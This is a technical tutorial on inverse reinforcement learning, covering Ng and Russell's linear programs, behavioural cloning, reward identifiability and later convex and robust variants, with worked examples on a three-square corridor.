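# Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a reward function from observed behaviour and learning to act on it

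## The problem and what is needed to pose it

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring a reward function from recorded behaviour. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation, with higher numbers for better ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour of a demonstrator, often called an "expert", and searches for a reward function that this behaviour would maximise. The demonstrator can be a person, an animal or a program. Researchers may use the inferred reward function to explain what the demonstrator is trying to achieve, or to train a machine.

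Driving on a motorway is easy to demonstrate but hard to write down as a reward function. A competent driver keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, stays off the kerb and away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and does not change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this list and say that although they can drive competently, they could not confidently assign weights to its items. They add that the true reward may be easy to state in English, for example as "personal happiness". An algorithm can use such a reward only if it can be computed from the positions of the cars.

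Engineers often instead adjust a hand-written reward until the behaviour looks right, with discouraging results. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. In 13 of them, the reward function rewarded habits that usually accompany good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, and so mixed advice on how to drive with a measure of how the drive turned out. Such advice can backfire, since a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian room. Knox and colleagues attribute the difficulty of designing a reward partly to delay, since much of a drive's value appears only at its end, and partly to the number of people with a stake in the drive, whose interests carry different weight in different regions. They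 proposed eight sanity checks for reward functions. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other general framework for validating a driving reward, and judged at least one of the eight checks impractical to carry out by hand.

### Rewards, values and policies

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. An MDP has states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), also called the dynamics, give the chance of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy assigns each state an action or a probability distribution over actions.

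A corridor of three squares, numbered 1 to 3, is small enough to work through by hand. The two actions, left and right, move a walker one square, and a move into an end wall leaves the walker in place. Each step that begins in square 3 earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the policy is "always go right".

- The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. A reward of 1 two steps from now is worth 0.9² = 0.81 today.
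- The state value V(s) is the expected discounted total of reward from state s onwards under the policy. In square 3 it is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so V(2) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and V(1) = 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.
- The action value Q(s, a) is the total for taking action a once in state s and following the policy afterwards: R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over the possible next states. In square 2, going left gives 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 and going right gives 9.

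A policy is optimal when no action in any state has a higher Q than the action the policy chooses. The walker's policy meets this condition, since the Q for moving right is 8.1 against 7.29 for left in square 1, 9 against 7.29 in square 2, and 10 against 9.1 in square 3.

### Taking the reward away

Suppose an observer can see the corridor and the walker but not the reward. The observer knows the states, actions, dynamics and discount factor, which together make up an MDP without its reward (written MDP\R by Abbeel and Ng). The observer also has some evidence of what the demonstrator does. This may be a complete policy, which gives an action for every state, but more realistically it is a set of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. The observer wants a reward function under which this behaviour is optimal or close to optimal. A reward of 1 in square 3 and 0 elsewhere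 makes the walker's behaviour optimal, but so do many other rewards, including 0 everywhere, so any practical method needs a further rule for choosing among them.

A motorway has far too many states for the observer to fit a separate reward to each. The common solution is to describe a state by features, which are measured properties such as lane or distance to the next car, and to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features and w the weights. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator used five features for the car's lane, counting the ground on each side of the road as a lane, and ten for the distance to the nearest car in that lane, so the unknown reward was defined by 15 weights.

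### Where the problem came from

In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked when a linear control law is optimal, meaning that it minimises some cost function, and answered this for systems with a single input. Engineers call this problem inverse optimal control, and Abbeel and Ng's later encyclopedia entry, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lists the two names as synonyms. Economists arrived at a similar problem through the statistics of consumer choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They note that economists, building on work by McFadden in 1973 and Rust in 1987, were inferring preferences from sequences of decisions, also within an MDP, well before computer scientists took up the problem.

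Russell (1998) posed the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour for machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng published three algorithms for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Two need the demonstrator's whole policy, one for a finite table of states and the other for state spaces that may be infinite. The third works from trajectories.

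Ng and Russell gave two motives for inverse reinforcement learning. The first is to find out what reward a natural system is maximising. Arora and Doshi, in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), note that Russell already had computational models of human and animal behaviour in mind, because such models are hard to specify directly. The second is apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a skill by watching someone who has it.

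These aims call for different standards of success. Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that an imitator can use a wrong reward as long as it helps the imitation, whereas anyone who wants to know a person's preferences needs the reward itself to be right. Abbeel and Ng's method is for apprenticeship. It guarantees a policy that performs about as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's unknown reward, but it does not guarantee finding that reward.

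### Copying the actions instead

Behavioural cloning is a simpler option for apprenticeship. It skips the reward and treats the demonstrations as a supervised learning problem, with states as inputs and the demonstrator's actions as labels. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe cloning as learning "how" an expert solves a task, and inverse reinforcement learning as learning "why" the expert behaves that way. Cloning also needs no model of the dynamics and none of the thousands or millions of practice steps that reinforcement learning can take.

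The classic objection is that a clone's errors compound. A clone that drifts a little towards the verge reaches states that the demonstrator never visited, where it has no examples to follow, and so it errs again. A two-minute drive at ten decisions a second has 1,200 steps. If a clone errs once in 10,000 steps and always recovers at once, it spends an average of 0.12 steps per drive doing the wrong thing. If it never recovers, the average is about 69. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the smaller figure and nearly quadruples the larger one.

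Foster, Block and Misra (2024) set out the general form of this argument in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. If a clone disagrees with the demonstrator at a rate ε in the states that the demonstrator visits, and the task lasts H steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, the clone's total reward can fall short of the demonstrator's by an amount of order εH². A three-state example that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010 attains that rate. But Foster and colleagues show that much of the penalty comes from the older analysis and its choice of loss function. They train the clone with the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the clone gave to the demonstrator's action. The shortfall then grows only in proportion to H if the demonstrator is deterministic and the clone uses one set of parameters at every time step. In their tests on a simulated walking robot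 and an Atari game, with the total reward rescaled so that H alone could not inflate it, longer tasks did not make the clone worse. The result assumes that the class of policies considered includes the demonstrator's own, and a demonstrator who acts at random can still force the quadratic rate. Even so, the result makes compounding error a weaker reason to avoid cloning.

No loss function makes up for missing examples, though. Suppose every demonstration in the corridor starts in square 2. The clone learns to go right in squares 2 and 3 but learns nothing about square 1, so if it is placed there, its move is a guess. A learner that has inferred a reward of 1 in square 3 and 0 elsewhere can calculate that going right from square 1 is worth more, 8.1 against 7.29. But the reward for square 1 is itself an extrapolation, because nobody has watched the demonstrator choose there.

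Abbeel and Ng ran a larger version of this comparison on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where each action had a 30% chance of failing and moving the agent in a random direction. The simplest alternative they tested copied the demonstrator's action in cells the demonstrator had visited and moved at random elsewhere. Inverse reinforcement learning approached the demonstrator's performance after a few trajectories, far fewer than the copying method needed. The setup favoured inverse reinforcement learning, because the true reward was an exact weighted sum of features the learner already had, an exact solver was available for the MDP, and the copying method could not generalise from one cell to its neighbour as a neural network might.

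The other argument for inferring a reward is that it can still apply when conditions change. Arora and Doshi point out that even a slight change in the noise of the dynamics can make a learned policy unusable while leaving the reward function as good as before. Economists depend on preferences carrying over in this way. Denmark has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that there are almost no records of how Danes behave under a low tax, so copying past behaviour could not show what they would do under one. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues instead inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what people with those preferences would do under other rates.

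The argument is sound for the true reward, but an inferred reward may agree with the true one only in the environment that produced the data. Skalse and Abate's longer study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), proves that for a wide range of assumptions about the demonstrator, there is no general guarantee of transfer once the dynamics or the discount factor change, however small the change. The corridor shows how transfer can fail. Suppose the reward depends on where a step ends as well as where it begins, and includes a penalty of 1,000 for going right from square 2 and landing in square 1. This never happens, so the penalty doesn't affect the walker's behaviour and the observer cannot rule it out. If the floor becomes slippery and one such step in a hundred ends in square 1, the expected penalty is 10, more than the 9 that square 2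 was worth, and a learner that maximises this reward will turn back. Assuming that the reward depends only on the current state rules out such a penalty, but the observer needs grounds for that assumption.

Cloning is therefore the better choice when demonstrations are plentiful and cover the states the learner will meet, when there is no simulator for training a policy, and when the learner will work under the same conditions as the demonstrator. If the demonstrator is still available, the DAgger algorithm of 2011 is an intermediate option. The learner acts, the demonstrator says what to do in the states it reaches, and the learner is trained on those answers. DAgger helps most in tasks where one wrong action does little lasting harm.

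### What to settle before starting

Anyone who still wants a reward has four things to know or assume before fitting one.

- The dynamics, or a simulator that stands in for them. A candidate reward is testable only if somebody can find out what behaviour is optimal for it, and that takes either a table of transition probabilities or a place to practise. The demonstrator and the learner should also face the same dynamics. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) cites several experiments in which performance dropped when they did not, and warns that estimating the demonstrator's dynamics from the recordings still leaves some mismatch.

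- The features. The list should include everything that the demonstrator might plausibly care about, and the demonstrations have to vary in those respects. Abbeel and Ng's simulated car always travelled at 25 metres per second, so their recordings held no information on how much a driver values speed. Small omissions are tolerable: their method's extra loss grows at most in proportion to the largest error that the missing features cause in the reward.

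- The discount factor. Give square 3 of the corridor a reward of 1, square 2 nothing and square 1 an unknown reward x, and suppose that the walker leaves square 1 and heads right. Staying put would have earned x at every step, and a little algebra shows that leaving is better exactly when x is less than γ. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 concludes that x is below 0.9. One who assumes γ = 0.5 concludes, from the same footsteps, that x is below 0.5.

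- How rational the demonstrator is. Skalse and Abate name three common assumptions: that the demonstrator acts optimally; that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its Q (Boltzmann rationality); or that the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random (causal entropy maximisation). They find that very mild errors in this assumption can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Nor can the recordings settle the matter, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, argue, since behaviour is the joint product of a reward and a way of planning for it. A walker who perfectly maximises a reward and a walker who perfectly minimises its negative take exactly the same steps, and the observer needs some other source of knowledge to tell them apart.

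## Choosing the reward that makes departures from the demonstrated actions cost most

In the simplest version of the problem, the observer has everything on that list and the demonstrator's complete policy. Ng and Russell's first algorithm handles this case. It also assumes a finite number of states, a reward that depends only on the current state, and a demonstrator who acts optimally. Under these assumptions, which real problems rarely meet, an exact formula describes the set of rewards that fit the behaviour, and choosing one of them requires no reinforcement learning.

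### Which rewards make a policy optimal

The first result in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. To keep the notation short, Ng and Russell relabel the actions so that the demonstrated action in every state is called a₁, and the policy becomes "always a₁". The corridor needs no relabelling, because the walker goes right everywhere.

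R is the list of rewards, one per state, and V is the list of state values under the demonstrated policy. P₁ is the table of transition probabilities for a₁, in which row i gives the chance of landing in each state after taking a₁ in state i. Pₐ is the same table for another action a. The derivation has three steps.

1. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever a₁ leads, so V = R + γP₁V. Collecting the V terms gives (I − γP₁)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. The inverse exists whenever γ is below 1. Its entry in row i and column j is the discounted number of visits that the demonstrator, starting in state i, will make to state j.

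2. The policy is optimal when no action in any state has a higher Q than a₁. Within Q, the reward R(s) is the same whichever action the demonstrator takes, and γ is a positive number common to all of them, so neither affects the comparison. All that matters is that a₁ leads to next states that are at least as valuable on average: P₁V ≥ PₐV, row by row, for every other action a.

3. Putting the formula for V from the first step into the second gives (P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a₁.

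Each step also works in reverse, so "always a₁" is optimal exactly when the rewards satisfy the condition. If the inequality is strict in every row and for every other action, "always a₁" is the only optimal policy. The condition is linear in the unknown rewards, so an observer can test a candidate reward with little computation and without searching for its optimal policy.

In the corridor, let the discount factor be 0.5 this time, which keeps the fractions simple, and call the unknown rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃. A walker who starts in square 1 and always goes right makes one visit to square 1, half a discounted visit to square 2 and, from then on, another half in total to square 3. So V(1) = r₁ + 0.5r₂ + 0.5r₃. In the same way V(2) = r₂ + r₃ and V(3) = 2r₃. Going left would instead lead from square 1 back to square 1, from square 2 to square 1, and from square 3 to square 2. The condition therefore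 has three rows:

- Square 1: V(2) − V(1) = −r₁ + 0.5r₂ + 0.5r₃ ≥ 0
- Square 2: V(3) − V(1) = −r₁ − 0.5r₂ + 1.5r₃ ≥ 0
- Square 3: V(3) − V(2) = −r₂ + r₃ ≥ 0

The middle row is the sum of the other two, so it adds no further constraint. The observer can infer from the walker's behaviour that square 3 is at least as good as square 2, and that square 1 is no better than the average of squares 2 and 3. If each reward can be anything from −1 to 1, exactly a quarter of the possible combinations meet both conditions.

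### Rewards that pass without explaining anything

Any constant reward, including zero, is degenerate: it makes the demonstrated policy optimal only because it makes every policy optimal. If every state has reward c, then every state has value c/(1 − γ), whichever actions are taken. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) points out this degeneracy for the zero reward.

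Adding a constant to a reward function under which the demonstrated actions are optimal gives another such function. A walker who gets 1 in square 3 and 0 elsewhere behaves exactly like one who gets −1 for each step begun in squares 1 and 2 and 0 in square 3. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number does not change behaviour either. So even with perfect data, the observer cannot recover the zero point or the scale of the reward.

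Degenerate rewards are a problem in practice as well as in theory. A solver given only the inequalities may return a reward of zero everywhere. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) warns that its own linear program, which combines several imperfect demonstrators, can yield a degenerate reward depending on how the solver breaks ties.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skanda Vaidyanath's review of the 2000 paper, explains why it isn't enough to require that the demonstrated policy be the only optimal one. This requirement rules out the zero reward, but it still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero and doesn't help the observer choose among the many that remain.

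### The principle of maximal loss

Among the rewards that make the demonstrated policy optimal, Ng and Russell choose the one under which departures from the demonstrated actions lose the most value. In each state, they subtract the Q-value of the best alternative action from that of the demonstrated action. The reward they choose maximises the sum of these gaps over all states. Each gap is the value lost by taking the best alternative action once and then following the demonstrated policy.

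This rule needs a limit. Doubling every reward doubles every gap, so without one the total could grow for ever. Ng and Russell require each reward to lie between −Rmax and Rmax. They also subtract a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the rewards (the L1 norm). The penalty works against small, scattered rewards and tends to leave most states at exactly zero, which they regard as a simpler explanation. The full problem is:

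maximise Σᵢ minₐ [(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R]ᵢ − λ Σᵢ |Rᵢ|

subject to (P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a₁, and −Rmax ≤ Rᵢ ≤ Rmax for every state i.

The expression in square brackets is the gap in next-state value for state i. Multiplying it by γ would give the gap in Q, but omitting this factor only changes the scale of λ.

The minimum and the absolute values are not linear, but each can be replaced by a new variable with linear constraints. For each state, a variable tᵢ replaces the minimum. It may not exceed the gap for any alternative action, so maximising the sum of the tᵢ pushes each one up to the smallest gap in its state. A second variable uᵢ, which must be at least Rᵢ and at least −Rᵢ, replaces the absolute value, and the penalty pushes it down to |Rᵢ|. The objective and constraints are now linear, so this is a linear program, which reliable solvers have handled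 for decades.

The sum counts every state once, no matter how often the demonstrator visits it, so a large gap in a rarely visited state adds as much as an equally large gap in a frequently visited one. This equal weighting is a reasonable choice when the observer knows the whole policy.

### Solving the corridor

Going right has only one alternative, so no minimum over alternatives is needed and the three gaps add up to −2r₁ − r₂ + 3r₃. With Rmax set to 1, lowering r₁ to −1 adds 2 to the total gap and λ to the penalty, so it increases the objective when λ is below 2. Lowering r₂ to −1 adds 1 to the gap for the same penalty, so it helps when λ is below 1. Raising r₃ to 1 adds 3, so it helps when λ is below 3.

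| λ | Reward (r₁, r₂, r₃) | Gaps in squares 1, 2 and 3 | Summed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | (−1, −1, 1) | 1, 3, 2 | 6 |
| 1 to 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | 1.5, 2.5, 1 | 5 |
| 2 to 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5, 1.5, 1 | 3 |
| above 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

All four rewards satisfy the optimality condition. The answer is not unique at the boundaries between rows. For instance, when λ is exactly 1, any r₂ from −1 to 0 does equally well, so two solvers may return different rewards.

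The jump to zero at λ = 3 is typical. Ng and Russell observed that the best reward is zero everywhere when λ is above a critical value, and well away from zero when λ is below it. Arthur Fischer's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), a short comparison of three methods, repeats their advice to set λ just below this value, which gives the simplest reward that still explains some of the behaviour. In the corridor this gives (0, 0, 1), the reward the walker had at the start of the example.

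That success depends largely on the example. If the walker also disliked square 1, so that the true reward was (−1, 0, 1), the policy would be the same, and the method would give the same answer, which would then be wrong. A λ just below the critical value works well for demonstrators with few goals, but the policy doesn't show whether a demonstrator has few goals.

### How to read the losses

Maximal loss is a rule for selecting a reward within a bound that the observer has set, so it isn't evidence of how much the demonstrator would really lose by doing something else. Suppose the walker likes square 2 nearly as much as square 3, so that the true reward is (0, 0.9, 1). The walker still goes right everywhere, but the true loss from stepping left once from square 3 is only 0.05 in Q. Under (0, 0, 1) the loss appears to be 0.5, and under (−1, −1, 1) it appears to be 1. With Rmax at 10 instead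 of 1, both inferred losses would be ten times larger. The observer learns that the walker doesn't gain by turning back, but the size of the inferred loss depends on the choice of Rmax and λ. A decision based on that size, such as how much it matters if a machine gets that step wrong, would depend on those choices too.

An observer could also reasonably maximise the smallest gap instead of the sum of the gaps, so that the demonstrator is not nearly indifferent in any state. In the corridor, with the same bounds and no penalty, this gives (−1, −1/3, 1) and a smallest gap of 4/3, compared with the gap of 1 that the summing rule leaves in square 1. Jordan Alexander notes in *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to the subject in The Gradient, that Ng and Russell allowed for other useful heuristics.

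Some later methods compare the expert with behaviour known to be worse, rather than with imagined departures from the demonstrated actions. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) selects the reward that maximises the difference in total reward between the expert and a suboptimal policy. In its experiments, a few suboptimal trajectories were enough to avoid a degenerate reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* also maximises this difference, using a baseline policy that the observer knows or assumes to be much worse than the demonstrators. It can also add constraints against rewards that make unobserved actions look optimal, and constraints from known differences in performance between demonstrators.

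If the worse policy is a walker who always goes left, and both walkers start in each square equally often, the difference between their total rewards is proportional to r₃ − r₁. Maximising this difference sets r₃ to 1 and r₁ to −1 but leaves r₂ undetermined, because the two walkers spend equal time in square 2. If the baseline really is worse, this rule is better founded than maximal loss, because it uses a fact about the world. But it can only determine rewards for states in which the two policies spend different amounts of time.

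### Too many states to list

The first algorithm needs one unknown per state and a matrix with a row and a column for every state, so it can't handle continuous states such as a car's position and speed. Ng and Russell's second algorithm replaces the table of rewards with a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w · φ(s).

Writing the reward as a weighted sum of features keeps the problem linear. Let Vᵢ be the value of the demonstrated policy if feature i were the entire reward. The value under the real reward is then w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + ⋯. The observer estimates each Vᵢ once, by any convenient method, and after that only the weights are unknown. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1, a limit that replaces the earlier bound Rmax.

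An infinite state space has infinitely many optimality conditions, one or more for each state. Ng and Russell impose them only on a large but finite sample of states, so the policy is not guaranteed to be optimal in the others. The features may also be too crude for any set of weights, apart from all zeros, to make the demonstrated policy exactly optimal. Ng and Russell therefore allow violations but penalize them by doubling negative gaps. The objective becomes the sum, over the sampled states, of the smallest p(gap), where p(x) = x for gaps of zero or more and p(x) = 2x for negative ones. Since p(x) is always the smaller of x and 2x, the same device as before turns this into a linear program.

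In the corridor example, suppose the observer uses a single feature, which is 1 in the two end squares and 0 in the middle, so that the reward is (w, 0, w). The gaps in squares 1, 2 and 3 are then −0.5w, 0.5w and w. A positive w violates the condition for square 1, and a negative w violates the conditions for squares 2 and 3, so the strict program's only solution is w = 0. Under the softer rule, w = 1 scores −1 + 0.5 + 1 = 0.5 and w = 0 scores 0, so the solution is w = 1.

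This reward is more useful than zero because it shows that square 3 is attractive, but it is wrong about square 1, where a learner trained on it would stay. The result also depends on the penalty multiplier. Fischer reports that Ng and Russell chose the value 2 heuristically, and in this example any multiplier above 3 would have brought back the answer of zero. It is sensible to solve the program with a few different multipliers and to list the sampled states where the gap is negative. If there are many such states, the features are probably missing something that the demonstrator cares about.

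### The first experiments

Ng and Russell tried the first algorithm on a 5 by 5 grid. The agent starts in the lower-left corner and heads for the upper-right corner, where it stays. Only the upper-right square carries a reward. The agent can move in the four compass directions, but each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction instead. The linear program has 25 unknown rewards and 75 optimality conditions, three for each square. In the paper's plots, the estimated reward becomes simpler as λ increases. The programmer Shaz-5 later reimplemented the task in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments* and recovered a reward close to the true one.

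In the grid, unlike the corridor, some of the demonstrator's choices are arbitrary. By symmetry, going up and going right are equally good from any square on the diagonal between start and goal, but the maximal-loss rule can still treat the demonstrator's choice there as a preference. Consider a block of four squares. The walker starts at the bottom left, wants to reach the top right and stay there, and goes by way of the top left. From either of the two intermediate squares, the walker can go on to the goal or return to the start. With γ at 0.5, the summed gap is three times the reward of the goal, minus twice the reward of the start, minus the reward of the bottom-right square. If λ is below 1, the program gives the bottom-right square a reward of −1, as if the walker had been avoiding it. Once λ is above 1, this negative reward disappears. Here the λ penalty prevents the program from reading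 too much into an arbitrary choice, which is a better argument for the penalty than simplicity.

The second algorithm was tested on the harder mountain-car task. A car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it must rock back and forth to build up speed. Its state is its position and velocity, its actions are to accelerate left, accelerate right or coast, and the true reward is −1 per step until it reaches the top. *IRL Experiment on Mountain Car*, a set of slides on a later reimplementation, lists the original settings. Ng and Russell made the reward a function of position alone, using a weighted sum of 26 evenly spaced bell-shaped curves. They divided the state space into 120 by 120 cells to model the dynamics, and imposed the optimality conditions at 5,000 states. A separate reward for each cell would have required 14,400 unknowns and a matrix of about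 207 million entries, whereas the curves required 26 weights.

According to Fischer, the resulting reward came very close to the true one and described the behaviour well. Shaz-5 also found that the algorithm captured the structure of the true reward. The results are encouraging for a first attempt, but both tasks suited the method. In each, the demonstrator was optimal and there was a single goal, which is the sort of reward that an algorithm favouring simple rewards will find. In the mountain-car task, making the reward depend on position and not on velocity also gave the program much of the answer in advance.

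### A convex program for a laptop

Many later methods for inferring a reward involve optimisation problems with several local optima, so the result can depend on where the search begins. This is awkward for a neuroscientist who wants to base further analyses on a reward inferred from an animal's behaviour. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) therefore returned to Ng and Russell's first program, which is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. They rewrote it in about 30 lines of code for CVXPY, a Python library that accepts optimisation problems in nearly the form used on paper.

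They tested it on a grid of 16 by 16 squares with five actions (the four directions and staying put) and a 10% chance of a random move. They gave the program, which has 512 variables and 2,560 inequality constraints, the complete optimal policy and set λ to 2 and Rmax to 100. Solving it took 1.65 seconds on a desktop processor. They say other methods generally need minutes for a grid of similar size. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one. This is the cosine of the angle between the two rewards when each is treated as a vector with one coordinate per square, so 1 means that they are proportional. The optimal policy under the recovered reward matched the true policy in 94% of the squares.

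The constraints force the demonstrated policy to be optimal for the recovered reward, so the mismatches that keep agreement at 94% must be in squares where that reward makes two actions equally good to within the solver's precision. In about 15 of the 256 squares, the planner picked the action the demonstrator didn't. The recovered reward doesn't explain the demonstrator's choice in those squares.

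The cosine similarity of 0.85 should be read with caution for a different reason. It depends on the zero point of the reward, which cannot be inferred from behaviour. In the corridor, (0, 0, 1) and (−1, −1, 0) differ only by a constant and lead to identical behaviour in every circumstance, yet their cosine similarity is 0. Although a high score is encouraging, a low one might mean only that the program's solution had a different zero point.

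To find the critical λ, Zhu and colleagues also give a formula for a value above which the reward is certain to be zero. With only one alternative action, as in the corridor, this value is the largest coefficient in the summed gap, ignoring signs. The corridor's coefficients are −2, −1 and 3, so the value is 3, which matches the table. With more actions the formula is harder to evaluate, so they recommend bisection, which means solving the program with a trial λ, raising λ if the reward is not zero, lowering it if it is, and stopping just below the value at which the reward becomes zero. Rmax can be any positive number, because it sets the size of the non-zero rewards but doesn't affect which states have them.

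The program can return zero because λ is too large or because the assumptions are wrong. Suppose a walker in the corridor shuttles between squares 1 and 2 but would stay in square 3 if placed there. Going from 1 to 2 instead of staying requires V(2) ≥ V(1), going from 2 to 1 instead of 3 requires V(1) ≥ V(3), and staying in 3 instead of going to 2 requires V(3) ≥ V(2). All three values must therefore be equal, which only a constant reward can achieve. Running the program again with λ = 0 distinguishes the two cases. If the summed gap is still zero, no permitted reward makes the demonstrated action strictly better than the alternatives in any state, and the problem is in the assumptions.

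One common cause is a demonstrator who pursues several goals in turn. A mouse that fetches water and then returns to its nest crosses the same spot in opposite directions, and no single reward based only on location explains both. Zhu and colleagues cut the recording into segments, one for each subgoal, and infer a separate reward for each. Within a segment, they require the behaviour to be optimal only in the states the demonstrator visited, and only compared with moves among those states. They treat any action that would lead out of those states as keeping the demonstrator where it is.

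They illustrate the method with a simulated snake on a 48 by 48 grid. The snake chases one reward at a time, and a new one appears at random after each catch. They told the program when each chase began and ended, but researchers studying real animals would first have to estimate those times, for example with a statistical method for detecting change points. Inferring a separate reward for each segment makes the method more flexible, but each reward is based on less data and explains less. With enough short segments, an observer could find a set of rewards to fit almost any behaviour.

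### When the dynamics are only estimates

All of these programs take the transition probabilities as given. In practice, the observer often has to estimate them by counting how often each action led to each state. Ng and Russell's program allows a reward under which another action is just as good as the demonstrated one. If the true probabilities differ slightly from the estimates, that other action may be better, and the demonstrated policy is then not optimal for the inferred reward.

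Komanduru and Honorio changed the program to allow for such errors. Their version minimizes the sum of the reward's absolute values while keeping every gap at least 1. This resembles a support vector machine, a standard method for classifying data that also keeps a margin. The minimum gap of 1 rules out the zero reward and all other constant rewards without λ or Rmax. In the corridor, the answer is (−0.5, 0, 1), with gaps of 1, 2 and 1.

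The method works only if some reward makes the demonstrated policy strictly better than every alternative. Komanduru and Honorio use a number β to measure the margin by which this holds. The best available β is the largest value the smallest gap can take among rewards whose absolute values add up to 1. For the corridor it is 2/3, from the reward (−1/3, 0, 2/3). They separate this case from two others. In the first, some rewards make the policy optimal, but each leaves a tie somewhere. No finite amount of data is then enough, because the slightest error in the estimates can change whether a reward appears to make the policy optimal. In the second, they say that only the zero reward makes the policy optimal. Non-zero constant rewards always do so too, so it is accurate to say that only degenerate rewards make it optimal.

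Each gap is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that come from the dynamics. If the error in each weight is at most ε, the error in each gap is at most ε times the sum of the absolute rewards. The program minimises that sum, which keeps it to at most 1/(β − ε). Since the estimated gaps are all at least 1, the true gaps cannot be negative as long as ε is at most β/2. Komanduru and Honorio show that, for n states and k actions, a number of observations of order n² log(nk)/β² is enough to make ε that small. The demonstrated policy is then optimal for the inferred reward under the true dynamics, with whatever probability below 1 the observer asks for, though the inferred reward may still differ from the demonstrator's.

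The bound is very pessimistic as a guide to how much data to collect. In the corridor, with γ at 0.5, each square equally likely as a starting point and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is about 170,000 observations. With γ at 0.9, it is about 112 million. An observer who knew that the moves were deterministic would need only six observations, one of each action in each square. The bound is more useful for showing what increases the data requirement, which rises with the square of the number of states, steeply as γ approaches 1, and without limit as the demonstrator's lead over the alternatives shrinks. In Komanduru and Honorio's experiments, their program did better than Ng and Russell's at finding rewards for which the demonstrated policy was optimal under the true dynamics.

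## Alternating between fitting a reward and reinforcement learning

Ng and Russell's first two programs compare the demonstrated action with each alternative, assuming that the demonstrator's policy takes over afterwards. An observer with only trajectories can't do this, because they don't show what the demonstrator would do in the states that the alternative leads to. The third algorithm therefore compares whole policies, looking for a reward function under which the demonstrator's policy collects more reward from the start of the task than any other. There are too many policies to check them all, so the algorithm adds policies to the comparison one at a time, using reinforcement learning to find each one.

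Of the three algorithms in the 2000 paper, only the one for trajectories alternates between fitting a reward and finding a policy. It enlarges its set of comparison policies on every iteration (Juneja, 2020), while the other two each solve a single linear program.

### The steps of the loop

Ng and Russell's loop requires an observer who can run any policy in a simulator and has a reinforcement learning algorithm that can find an optimal policy for any reward.

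1. Estimate the demonstrator's value for each feature. For feature i, add up φᵢ(s₀) + γφᵢ(s₁) + γ²φᵢ(s₂) + … along each trajectory and average the totals over all the trajectories. The result is an estimate of Vᵢ from the second algorithm. The list of these averages, one per feature, makes up the demonstrator's feature expectations, written μ_E.

2. Pick a policy at random, run it in the simulator and compute its feature expectations, μ₁, in the same way.

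3. Reward step: choose the weights w, each between −1 and 1, that maximise the demonstrator's total lead over the policies found so far. The lead over policy j is w · μ_E − w · μⱼ, and negative leads count double, as in the second algorithm.

4. Policy step: find a policy that is optimal for the reward R(s) = w · φ(s).

5. Run the new policy in the simulator, add its feature expectations to the set, and go back to step 3.

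The reward step is a small linear program with one weight per feature, and the policy step takes almost all the computing time. Ng and Russell repeat the cycle until they are satisfied with the reward. Abbeel and Ng later added a definite stopping rule.

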